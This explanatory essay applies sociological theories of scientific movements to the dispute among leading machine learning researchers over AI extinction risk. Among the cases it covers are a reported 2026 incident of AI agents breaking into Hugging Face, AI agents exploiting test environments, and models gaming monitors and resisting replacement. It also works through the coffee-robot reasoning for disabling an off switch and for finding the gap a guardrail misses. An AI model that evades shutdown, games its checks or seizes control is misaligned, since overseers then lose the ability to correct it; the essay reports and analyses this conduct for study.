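# Senior machine learning skeptics of AI extinction risk, and what a split among eminent insiders does to a dissenting movement

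## The theory, the researchers and the dispute

Leading machine learning researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the closest thing computer science has to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the training of the large neural networks behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, but LeCun rejects the warning. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun isn't worried about it "at all" and thinks the executives who repeat the warning are doing harm.

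All three are high-status insiders, meaning researchers whose prizes, citations or posts give them authority within the field. GZERO Media's *AI pioneers share prestigious engineering prize* (2025) lists them among the seven winners of that year's Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Bengio is the most cited living scientist, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Because the three disagree, people can't settle the question simply by deferring to a founder of deep learning.

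The argument grew much louder in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them, inside badly designed test environments. But Bengio told CBS News that the incident had led him to think things could go wrong sooner than he had estimated. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) credits his resignation with helping to prompt Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of other AI companies to call for a slowdown.

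### The argument for extinction risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a loss of human control over the future that would be about as severe and as permanent. The basic argument that AI poses such a risk has four steps:

1. Developers build AI systems to achieve goals, and they are on course to build systems far better at this than people are.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has more control over its surroundings, so a system may adopt survival and control as subgoals without anyone asking for them.
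3. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system care about human welfare as well as about its goal.
4. A system much smarter than people could therefore take control away from them, and people who had lost control could not correct the mistake.

Hinton gave a version of this in September 2026, as Ma (2026) recounts in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In his example, someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that the person wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton therefore grants that more intelligence could remove the crudest misunderstandings, but he worries that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it. At present, he said, the systems' "main concern is to achieve whatever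 goal you give them", and a system far smarter than humans would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

The argument does not require AI to be malicious or conscious. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that Hinton thinks some existing systems may be conscious, but someone who finds that absurd could still accept all four steps. The argument also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to do harm, a danger Hinton raises separately.

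Someone can accept the argument without thinking that extinction is likely. In an AFP interview published in The Straits Times as *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, Bengio called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and added that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. Below, "warners" are researchers who say that AI extinction risk deserves serious attention, and "skeptics" are researchers who dismiss it. Neither term implies that the group is right.

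Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times higher than Ng's, even though it covers a decade rather than a century.

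### A theory of movements in science

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) developed a theory that bears on disputes like this one, though they didn't have AI in mind. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, they set out to explain the social conditions under which a new school of thought is most likely to emerge, gain prestige and achieve some institutional stability. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program, or a "project for thought", "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community".

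In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser draws some consequences of the definition from the original article. A movement has a more or less coherent program, and its core practices go against what the field normally expects. It depends on organized collective action and lasts for a limited time. It is also political in a modest sense, because changing what a field studies changes who gets the attention, the jobs and the money. AI safety, the effort to make advanced AI systems controllable and harmless, meets these conditions fairly easily. The opposition of LeCun and Ng is consistent with its being a movement, because resistance is part of the definition and a program that nobody resisted would be ordinary research.

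Frickel and Gross then offer four propositions. The most relevant here, the insider proposition, is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints against what they see as the central tendencies of the day. The reasoning is that people rarely break with their colleagues without a real grievance, and that an established professor can survive a bad bet that would end a graduate student's career. Hinton and Bengio are examples in AI safety. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio told CBS News that he had made "a big pivot" towards safety and should have seen the most serious risks earlier. Both object to the push for ever more capable systems, which is central to their field.

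According to the theory, movements are also more likely to succeed when structural conditions give them access to key resources, such as research funding, jobs, prestige and rare equipment, which in AI mostly means computing power. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop a safer kind of AI, is a well-funded example. The governments of Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, The Straits Times reports.

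To recruit, a movement needs places as well as money. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to local sites where its members can have sustained contact with possible recruits. Frickel and Gross mention laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments. In AI safety's university student groups, undergraduates read the movement's books together and hear about careers in the field. The movement has also relied heavily on web forums, which are hardly local but have served much of the same purpose.

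The remaining proposition, on framing, is that a movement's success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that resonate with people in the field. Hinton has compared AI regulation to the safety testing of medicines, an argument he said went over well with members of Congress, but legislators are outside the field. Bengio gave CBS News an analogy that fits the proposition better. Current training, he said, is like rewarding drivers for arriving sooner while placing speed detectors along the highway. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. This analogy presents a fear about the fate of humanity as a defect in a training method, which a machine learning researcher could write a paper about.

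The theory is weaker than its title suggests. Frickel and Gross based it on a varied set of successful and failed cases, not a systematic sample of movements. Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies alone reveal little about the broader forces at work, and that he was still looking for a way to identify and code movements across disciplines. The essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects to the phrase "general theory". It describes the theory as generalizations about conditions that help or hinder movements, with too little on how particular institutions and networks produce the result. All four propositions are about likelihoods, so no single case can refute them.

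The insider proposition concerns whether a movement emerges. Whether it then succeeds depends on resources, recruiting sites and framing, and prestige is one resource among several. Eminent supporters might therefore help start a movement without being able to win its argument.

### Outsiders first, insiders later

AI safety began with people outside the machine learning establishment. Its best-known early advocate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, taught himself the subject and has argued for about twenty years that AI would kill everyone once it became powerful enough, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*. In 2000 he co-founded the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its aim at first was to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, but within a few years it changed to making that AI safe. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute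 at Oxford in 2005 and brought the argument to many more readers with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

A community of bloggers, philosophers, programmers and donors grew around them. Many met through the forum LessWrong or through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with money and careers. They wrote essays and forum posts more often than papers for machine learning conferences, and most had no standing in the field, though they did think about how to gain it. Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel in 2014 while running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so at least one leader of the movement had read the sociology of movements.

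Some insiders began warning about AI before most of the others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was warning about the control of advanced AI by the mid-2010s. But the large change came in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the most advanced systems. Hinton's departure from Google became public at the start of May. By the end of that month Hinton, Bengio and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By then Bengio was also saying "You could say I feel lost" about his life's work, in an interview reported by Pringle (2023) in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers'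 says he has regrets*.

Their arrival left the field divided. LeCun dismissed their warnings from the start. Researchers who study the harm that AI systems already do raised another objection. Fortune (2023) quoted Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had forced out, as saying that Hinton was skipping over discrimination and hate speech to "worry about something farther off". Her complaint was about priorities, and someone could share it while believing that the distant danger is real.

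This order of events fits poorly with the insider proposition, since the movement was more than 20 years old when its most eminent supporters joined. One could reply that "more likely" leaves room for exceptions. A more interesting defense is that there were two movements, one of outsiders that began around 2000 and one inside machine learning that got properly under way only once people like Russell, Bengio and Hinton took up the complaint. That seems plausible, because a challenge to a field's priorities is different when it comes from within the field. But it also makes the proposition rather too easy to defend, since one can always date the "real" start of a movement to when someone famous joined.

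### Who is on which side

The table lists the people who will come up most often, and a few others who show the range of opinion. Some are hard to classify. Wendy Hall has said that some of the alarm from AI companies could be marketing ahead of their stock market debuts, but in saying so she doubts their motives and doesn't claim that the risk is zero. Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* places Demis Hassabis "in the middle", although he calls the risks too serious to ignore. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, is even harder to classify. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea of extinction by 2030 but also says that AI carries many real risks.

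| Person | Post | Main honor | Position | Source for position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Professor emeritus, University of Toronto; formerly at Google | Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024; Turing Award, 2018 | Warner: AI may derive subgoals that lead it to take control | Ma |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal; co-president of LawZero | Turing Award, 2018 | Warner: companies should stop building ever more capable systems | CBS News |
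| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | IJCAI Award for Research Excellence, 2022 | Warner: compares the risk from superintelligent AI to nuclear war | NDTV Profit |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 2024 | Between the camps: "smart regulation" and cautious optimism | Business Standard |
| Wendy Hall | Professor, University of Southampton; adviser to the UN on AI | Dame Commander of the British Empire, 2009 | Doubter: some of the alarm may be marketing | NDTV Profit |
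| Andrew Ng | Founder, DeepLearning.AI; co-founder, Coursera | IJCAI Computers and Thought Award, 2009 | Skeptic: the warnings are "much more science fiction than science" | Constantin |
| Yann LeCun | Founder, AMI Labs; formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | Turing Award, 2018 | Skeptic: the recent incidents were "totally preventable" | Forlini |

Frickel told Muehlhauser that movements and counter-movements regularly form against each other in science, and that the fight over climate change is only an unusually visible case. The insider proposition covers the complaints of eminent people but doesn't address what happens when others of the same rank think the complaint is nonsense. The eminent supporters might still bring the movement legitimacy, meaning that universities, funders and governments accept its work or its warnings as a proper subject for research, funding or policy, whether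 or not they agree with its conclusions. Or the movement might stay contested, with lasting institutional support but a substantial body of recognized experts who still reject its central claim. The two can overlap, since a government can pay for research into a danger that half its advisers think is imaginary.

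## What the theory predicts when eminent insiders disagree

The split over extinction risk is a counter-status contest, a dispute in which a movement's eminent supporters face opponents of similar rank, so rank alone can't settle whom to believe. Frickel and Gross wrote little about such contests, and nobody seems to have published an application of their theory to this one. Predicting what will happen to AI safety requires combining their propositions with other work on how movements meet opposition. The three predictions below, and the two numerical examples that lead up to them, are new and combine these sources.

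### What the insider proposition leaves open

Frickel and Gross's insider proposition concerns only how likely a movement is to begin. According to *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on their article, all four of their propositions hold only when other things are equal. So if two fields are alike except that a few eminent people in one have a serious complaint, a new movement is more likely in that field. But other things are not equal when one Turing Award winner has the complaint and another thinks it is nonsense.

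The proposition rests on the idea that eminent people can survive being wrong, which helps a little in predicting what happens when they disagree. Neither Hinton nor Bengio loses a job or a reputation because of LeCun's scorn, so eminent opposition should do little to stop a movement from starting. It could do more harm later, when the movement needs people whose careers might not survive a mistake. A doctoral student who hears one famous professor call AI safety urgent and another call it a fantasy has a good reason to pick a different topic.

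A movement can also start without eminent support. According to *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross also describe movements that start when people from outside a field's usual membership suddenly enter it. Their example is the women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the prevailing wisdom didn't match their own experience. Early AI safety looks somewhat more like this, except that most of its first members never entered machine learning.

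Frickel and Gross discuss rivalry between movements, but in the summary in *R5*, competing movements are rarely outright opponents. They compete because an intellectual field has room for only a few positions at a time, and each movement needs a positive vision of its own to attract people. Sometimes one group monopolizes the prestige and endangers the rest, but several can also do well together. This account fits rival schools of sociology fairly well. It fits LeCun and Ng less well, because they deny that the movement's main problem exists and could win that argument without founding a school or recruiting anyone.

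Frickel and Gross treat an idea's acceptance as the result of social processes and set aside whether the idea is true, so even if their theory predicted AI safety's fortunes perfectly, that would not be evidence about the risk of extinction. They also left outcomes between a movement's total success and total failure to later research, and most of the plausible outcomes for AI safety are in that range.

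Frickel came closer to the problem in his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, where he used climate change to explain how movements and counter-movements fight in science. In his account, climate change deniers were the first to realize that good data wouldn't decide the matter, and they built a movement that blocked policy on greenhouse gases. Climate scientists responded with better data and theories, but they also organized. Frickel thinks it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, a good idea is necessary, but its champions must also build the alliances to overturn an orthodoxy or defeat challengers.

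This was a remark about a single case, made in an interview, and the case only partly matches the AI dispute. Climate scientists could point to near-agreement among specialists, which neither side in the AI dispute can do while founders of deep learning are on both.

### Incumbents, challengers and divided elites

In *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, Fligstein and McAdam (2011) give opponents a larger role. They divide social life into fields, in which people or organizations compete with a shared understanding of what is at stake, who has power and which tactics are acceptable. An office or an industry can be a field. Incumbents have disproportionate influence over their field, and its rules tend to favor them. Challengers have less privileged positions and usually a different idea of how the field should work, but most of the time they conform and wait for an opportunity.

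When a crisis comes, incumbents first try to restore the old order, often with the state's help. They may also make concessions to some challengers or bring them into a ruling coalition, which changes the field without overturning it. Outsiders can compete effectively because the field's conventions don't bind them. Their success depends on how strong the incumbents are, whether challengers already inside the field join them, and what position the state takes. Fligstein and McAdam think a real transformation is uncommon. It becomes more likely with some combination of an unusually severe outside shock, the defection of some incumbents or their allies, and a united front among nearly all the challengers.

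AI safety meets some of these conditions. Hinton and Bengio are incumbents who defected. ChatGPT was a shock, though it came from a company within the field. But the challengers are far from united. Margaret Mitchell, for example, wanted different priorities from Hinton's. The theory therefore predicts that AI safety is more likely to win concessions than to transform the field.

It isn't obvious who the incumbents are, though. LeCun and Ng look like incumbents because they defend the general direction of the field. But Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have joined in the warnings, and few people have more influence over AI than the heads of the largest AI companies. Fligstein and McAdam allow for such cases. Where the parties have roughly equal strength, they expect coalitions, which may include both incumbents and challengers. They also accept that some conflicts stay unsettled for a very long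 time, such as the one over the state of Israel, which had lasted more than 60 years when they wrote.

The weakness of their account is that almost anything that happens to AI safety will fit it. It allows for four outcomes after a crisis: the old order returns with adjustments, the field falls apart, its members divide it into separate territories, or challengers build a new one.

Tarrow, a scholar of political protest, argues in *Power in Movement* that people's decisions to protest depend more on their opportunities than on lasting social or economic conditions. He counts divided elites and influential allies among the main opportunities. When elites are divided, some of their members might gain by supporting a movement that a united elite could ignore or suppress. Kriesi notes that Tarrow added conflict among elites to an earlier list, and objects that its relation to the other items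 "remains, however, rather unclear".

An appendix to the chapter *Are Protestors Opportunists?* offers a rough test. For *Fifty Cases of Political Contention*, analysts judged whether each of four kinds of opportunity was clearly important to a movement, in cases from French peasant revolts in 1789 to the Taliban in the 1990s. Elite divisions and elite allies were each important in 24 cases, increasing access to the political system in only eight, and declining repression in seven. In 18 of the 24 cases with important divisions, allies were important too, which suggests that a split helps a movement largely by giving it allies.

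But divisions weren't important in 26 of the table's cases, so movements can do without them. Divisions mattered in seven of the 22 movements in fully democratic settings, compared with 17 of the other 28. Science is probably closer to the democratic cases, because scientists don't go to prison for unpopular research programs. The table's judgments are also fairly uncertain, since most depend on one analyst's reading of one or two sources.

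Even a firm result would explain more about how movements start than about how they end. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunity*, notes that researchers developed the main theories of social movements to explain their emergence and development, and that these theories do little to explain outcomes. Goldstone (2004) argues that the state, allies, counter-movements and the general public all influence a movement's outcomes. This is surely right, but hard to turn into a forecast. The split among deep learning's founders may help explain how AI safety gained a place in machine learning after 2023 without showing whether the movement will achieve its goals.

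### Who gets to call it science

Eminent opponents can also try to place a claim outside science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this boundary-work. Philosophers have never agreed on what separates science from everything else, but scientists routinely draw the line by attributing to science whatever qualities exclude a particular rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and pure when he contrasted it with engineering.

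Gieryn found three goals that make boundary-work likely. Scientists may want to extend their authority into someone else's territory. They may want to keep jobs and money from rivals who also claim to be scientists, and so call them amateurs or pseudoscientists. Or they may want to protect their independence by blaming outsiders for the bad consequences of their work. Ng was clearly trying to keep a rival claim out when he dismissed the extinction warnings as science fiction.

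Gieryn's example of exclusion is phrenology, the belief that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, anatomists and their allies accused George Combe, phrenology's leading promoter there, of having religious ambitions, making claims too vague to test and appealing to the public instead of to experts. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged him to "produce a single practical anatomist who will consent to stake his reputation" on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts couldn't judge it fairly because most of them had already expressed their contempt for it, and he compared himself to Galileo and Newton. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and he failed to get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. But researchers in physiological psychology adopted some of the ideas of phrenology's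 founder, Franz Joseph Gall, while still excluding Combe.

Before 2023, a skeptic could have put a version of Hamilton's challenge to the AI safety movement, and the movement could have named only a few good people in reply, such as Stuart Russell. Now it can name several. This may be the most valuable thing Hinton and Bengio have given the movement. Skeptics can no longer dismiss those who warn of extinction as people who don't understand neural networks. They have to argue that a claim is unscientific even though some of the field's leading scientists make it, which is much harder. They can still make that argument, because a Nobel laureate's support doesn't make a claim testable.

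Gieryn stresses that people who do boundary-work aren't necessarily acting in bad faith. They can also be right about the claim in dispute, as the anatomists were about phrenology. People who warn about AI risk do boundary-work too. When Bengio compares AI training to a highway with speed detectors, he presents his fear as an engineering problem rather than science fiction.

How dissenters respond also makes a difference. Delborne (2008), in *Transgenes and Transgressions*, studied David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, who reported in 2001 that they had found DNA from genetically modified crops in Mexican maize. People inside and outside science attacked their credibility. Delborne argues that dissenters under such attack can follow the conventions of scientific debate, by gathering evidence and recruiting scientific allies, or take the dispute into politics and demand new relations between scientists,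 institutions and the public. The political response can be powerful, but it often provokes sanctions from colleagues.

People who warn of AI extinction risk have done both conventional research and political campaigning. Bengio's research at LawZero mostly follows the field's conventions, while an open letter calling for a pause in AI development is explicitly political. If colleagues tolerate the research but punish the campaigning, the movement's research could succeed while its main warning gains little support.

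### How much a split should move an observer

Officials and funders who can't assess arguments about neural networks may reasonably ask who accepts them. Bayes' theorem gives how far the answer should shift their beliefs. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that an observer gives a probability of 10 percent to the claim that AI extinction risk deserves serious attention. In odds, that is 1 to 9. The rule for taking account of new evidence is:

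new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If an eminent researcher is three times as likely to issue a warning when the claim is true as when it is false, each warning has a ratio of 3, and an equally strong dismissal has a ratio of 1/3.

These ratios are valid only if each person's statement is separate evidence. But Hinton and Bengio have long been close colleagues, and both might have taken their view from the same arguments. In that case the observer should count their warnings as one. The dismissal may also be less informative than it looks. If the skeptic is an optimist by temperament, who would dismiss the claim with a probability of 0.6 if it deserved attention and 0.9 if it didn't, the ratio for the dismissal is 0.6/0.9, or 2/3.

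| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 10% |
| Two independent warnings | 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1 | 50% |
| Two independent warnings, one equally strong dismissal | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 = 1/3 | 25% |
| Two warnings from one source, one equally strong dismissal | 1/9 × 3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 10% |
| Two independent warnings, one predictable dismissal | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 2/3 = 2/3 | 40% |
| Two warnings from one source, one predictable dismissal | 1/9 × 3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | 18% |

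The same two warnings and one dismissal, from the same three people, can therefore leave the observer's estimate anywhere from 10 to 40 percent. At 10 percent, the observer has learned nothing from three of the most eminent researchers in the field. The estimate depends on how each of them formed their opinion, which a list of their prizes doesn't show.

A warning is also weak evidence when it is predictable, as when it comes from a researcher who has always been gloomy about technology or whose laboratory raises money by citing the danger. Hinton and Bengio do fairly well by this standard because both changed their minds late in their careers. LeCun's dismissal is more informative than one from somebody who has never heard the case, because he knows his fellow prizewinners' arguments well.

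The result also depends on which claim the observer is judging. "Deserves serious attention" is a weak claim, and a person could accept it while putting the chance of extinction at one in 100. An observer judging the claim "AI will probably cause extinction" would start with much lower odds that it is true, and eminent people who say only that the danger is real would raise those odds less.

### How many gatekeepers have to agree

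When gatekeepers are split, a project's chances depend heavily on how many of them must approve it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four gatekeepers decide independently and each has a 50 percent chance of favoring a project. A project that needs only one approval fails only if all four refuse, so its chance of passing is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. If it needs all four approvals, its chance is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

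Research is usually closer to the project that needs one supporter, and legislation to the project that needs everybody. A scientist turned down by three foundations can take money from a fourth, and a paper rejected by one conference can go to another. But a bill in the United States normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president.

Skeptics therefore have much more power over laws than over research. Suppose they persuade all four gatekeepers to be a bit more reluctant, so that each now has a 30 percent chance of favoring the project. A project that needs only one supporter still passes 76 percent of the time, while one that needs all four passes less than 1 percent of the time.

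Real gatekeepers read the same news, consult the same advisers and watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. If all four always decide alike, both projects pass 50 percent of the time and the advantage of needing only one supporter disappears. If they follow a common adviser half the time and decide independently the other half, the project that needs only one supporter passes 72 percent of the time and the other passes 28 percent.

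Gatekeepers in AI are unlikely to decide independently, for at least two reasons. Some funders follow others, and four foundations that all defer to one donor are effectively one gatekeeper. Also, after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, every official hears the same news on the same day. This helps projects that need everyone's agreement, so a law has its best chance of passing just after such an incident.

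### Three rival predictions

Combining these arguments in different ways gives three predictions about what happens to AI safety. All three are compatible with Hinton and LeCun continuing to disagree, so their disagreement alone doesn't favor any one prediction.

**Support from one faction is enough for legitimacy.** On this view, a movement needs only some eminent people on its side. Hinton and Bengio protect it from the charge of amateurism and act as the influential allies in Tarrow's theory, and their opponents can't undo either effect. If this is right, we would expect universities, funders and governments to treat both the research and the extinction warning as proper subjects even while LeCun and Ng go on objecting. We would also expect officials to cite the eminent warners as a reason to act, and the skeptics' objections to have little effect on who gets jobs, grants and invitations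 to advise. Evidence that institutions held back because of the skeptics would count against this view.

If the theory is right, acceptance should have risen after the spring of 2023, when Hinton and Bengio spoke out, but ChatGPT had been released a few months earlier, which weakens timing as a test. A better test would be a comparison with another worry about AI that ChatGPT made urgent but that no Turing Award winner took up. If institutions accepted that worry just as quickly, the eminent supporters probably didn't cause the rise in acceptance.

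The split produces a lasting stalemate. This follows from Fligstein and McAdam's remarks on fields without a dominant party, and from Frickel's view that movements and counter-movements prompt each other to organize. Officials would cite disagreement among experts as a reason to wait. Hiring committees and conference organizers would divide over safety research, and the share of researchers on each side would barely change for years. Money and attention would rise after each incident and then fall back.

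Having equally eminent people on both sides may not be enough to sustain a stalemate. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns. But the gun rights movement, which had more stable revenue, kept growing for longer. If the same holds for AI, it matters which side can still pay its staff in years when the issue gets little attention. A steady gain by either side would be evidence against a stalemate, even if prizewinning researchers were evenly split between them.

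**Research gains legitimacy while the extinction claim stays contested.** A research program can survive on a few willing funders, but governments won't base laws on a claim about human extinction until nearly everyone accepts it. Skeptics who can no longer exclude the people who warn of extinction can still try to exclude the claim. If that happens, we should expect major machine learning conferences to publish safety research by people who find extinction far-fetched. We should expect governments to pay for testing AI systems and to justify it mainly by citing hacking, fraud or unreliability. Surveys should show that many more researchers support safety research than take extinction seriously, and the gap should persist.

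This prediction differs from the view that one faction is enough because it expects the extinction claim to remain disputed, and it differs from a stalemate because it expects the research to be accepted. Since it combines a success with a failure, it is the safest of the three predictions and needs a strict test. It would be wrong if only a handful of skeptics remained and governments began to write laws specifically against extinction, or if universities stopped hiring people to work on AI safety. It would also be in doubt if the research won acceptance only by giving up everything distinctive and becoming ordinary reliability engineering under a new name. That would not count as a success for the movement, just as psychologists' use of some of Gall's ideas does not count as a success for phrenology.

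## What the skeptics have said, and the replies

Some of the skeptics' arguments are about the technology, such as LeCun's claim that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. The rest are about the people who warn of the danger, such as Ng's claim that many of them want publicity. Even if an argument about motives is correct, it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, because people can benefit from warning about a real danger.

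The claims about technology bear directly on the four-step argument for extinction risk. LeCun doubts that the industry's current methods will produce machines much more capable than people, denies that such machines would seek control, and thinks designers can make them safe. Ng mostly argues the last point.

### Whether language models can reach human level

LeCun has argued for years that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are a dead end. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) reported his prediction that they were a passing fad. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reported his argument more fully, from a talk on April 1. These models learn from text, he said, so they can be fluent about a physical world that they don't understand. But a machine that acts needs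 to predict what its actions will do. LeCun wants to give it a world model, which predicts how an action would change the current state of the world. The machine can then try out many actions in the model and carry out the one with the best predicted result. He thinks almost none of today's agents can do this, which makes them bad at acting and possibly dangerous.

If he is right, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a method that can't produce the kind of machine the extinction argument is about. But he doesn't think every method will fail. He said in 2023 that there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023). At Brown he said that, at the very best, researchers might believe within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI.

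Bengio's account of how companies train these models answers part of LeCun's objection. He explained in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that imitating human text is only the first stage of training. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes successful behavior more likely. They train the models on problems with checkable answers and on tasks that involve using software or dealing with people, and they also reward behavior that human raters like. Bengio thinks it is reasonable to treat the result as a system that searches, roughly, for the actions most likely to achieve its goals. Larger models with more training are better at this search.

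Recent results favor Bengio here. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, although a mathematician at New York University says the company built on his work, as BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) reports. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July found their own way through several unfamiliar computer systems. Both tasks require more than fluency. LeCun could still be right that language models lack something they would need in a kitchen or a factory, since mathematics and hacking both take place inside computers. But an AI that can do both, and can pay or persuade people to do the rest, may not need physical skills.

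LeCun's alternative is also less comforting than one might expect, because a machine that compares possible futures and picks the one that best satisfies its objective is closer than a chatbot to the machine in the extinction argument. If his new company, AMI Labs, builds one, its safety will depend on what the objective is and on what the machine does when people get in the way.

### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

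LeCun told reporters in Paris in June 2023 that the fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued in a 2019 magazine essay that people compete for power because they evolved as social animals, and dominance helped them leave more offspring. Machines have no such history, they said, and intelligence alone doesn't supply the drive. There is some everyday evidence for this, since the cleverest people in most organizations don't run them and often don't want to. LeCun was still describing domination as a biological trait in October 2026, according to the French report *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*.

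Stuart Russell replied in a public exchange with LeCun that year with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability *p* that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the switch without a penalty, its expected reward is 1. So the robot does better by disabling the switch whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival or power.

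Bengio makes the same point about real systems and adds a cause that LeCun's argument leaves out. These models learn to imitate text written by people, and self-preservation is a very common theme in that text. LeCun accuses the warners of projecting human nature onto machines, but training a machine to imitate people gives it something like human nature.

If models resist replacement mainly because they imitate people, developers could reduce the problem by changing the training text. But if models resist because survival helps them achieve other goals, the problem should get worse as they get better at planning, whatever text they learned from.

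The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a more basic doubt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his discussion of the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he says he is much less confident of disaster than they are. He doesn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice. If they aren't, greater intelligence might tend to bring better goals, and the coffee robot would be a poor model of a superhuman machine.

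### Whether engineers can make it safe

LeCun replies that nobody would be foolish enough to build the coffee robot. Designers would give a machine guardrails along with its objective, so it could act only within limits they chose. In the example, suppose that *p* is 5 percent and that disabling the switch carries a penalty of 1. The robot's expected value is then 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 0 if it disables it, so it leaves the switch alone.

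The hard part is covering every way of disabling the switch. Suppose there are 100 ways, and the guardrail covers 99. A robot that can only pick one at random has an expected reward of 0.01 for trying, so it leaves the switch alone. But a robot that can work out which way the guardrail misses will use it and get the full reward of 1. A guardrail that stops a weak planner can therefore fail against a strong one. Bengio's speed detectors have the same problem, because they slow drivers down only where the drivers expect them.

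LeCun would presumably say that guardrails will improve with experience. He told the reporters in Paris that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one, yet engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable. He added that if a company realizes its AI isn't safe, "you just don't build it". Ng also compares AI to aviation. According to NDTV Profit, he told a conference in New Delhi in October 2026 that engineers still can't control airplanes perfectly but control them pretty well, after many rounds of finding and fixing problems. He thinks AI is in the middle of the same process. This is a good argument against anyone who wants proof of safety in advance, because nobody had that for airplanes either.

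Trial and error works only if the early failures are small enough to learn from. Engineers could learn from a plane crash because plenty of other planes and people remained. Yudkowsky has argued for years that the first serious failure of a superhuman AI might leave nobody to make the repairs. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the company always tries to patch the holes its models find in their test environments, but can't patch everything a creative AI could do. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what anyone should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI couldn't contain this one.

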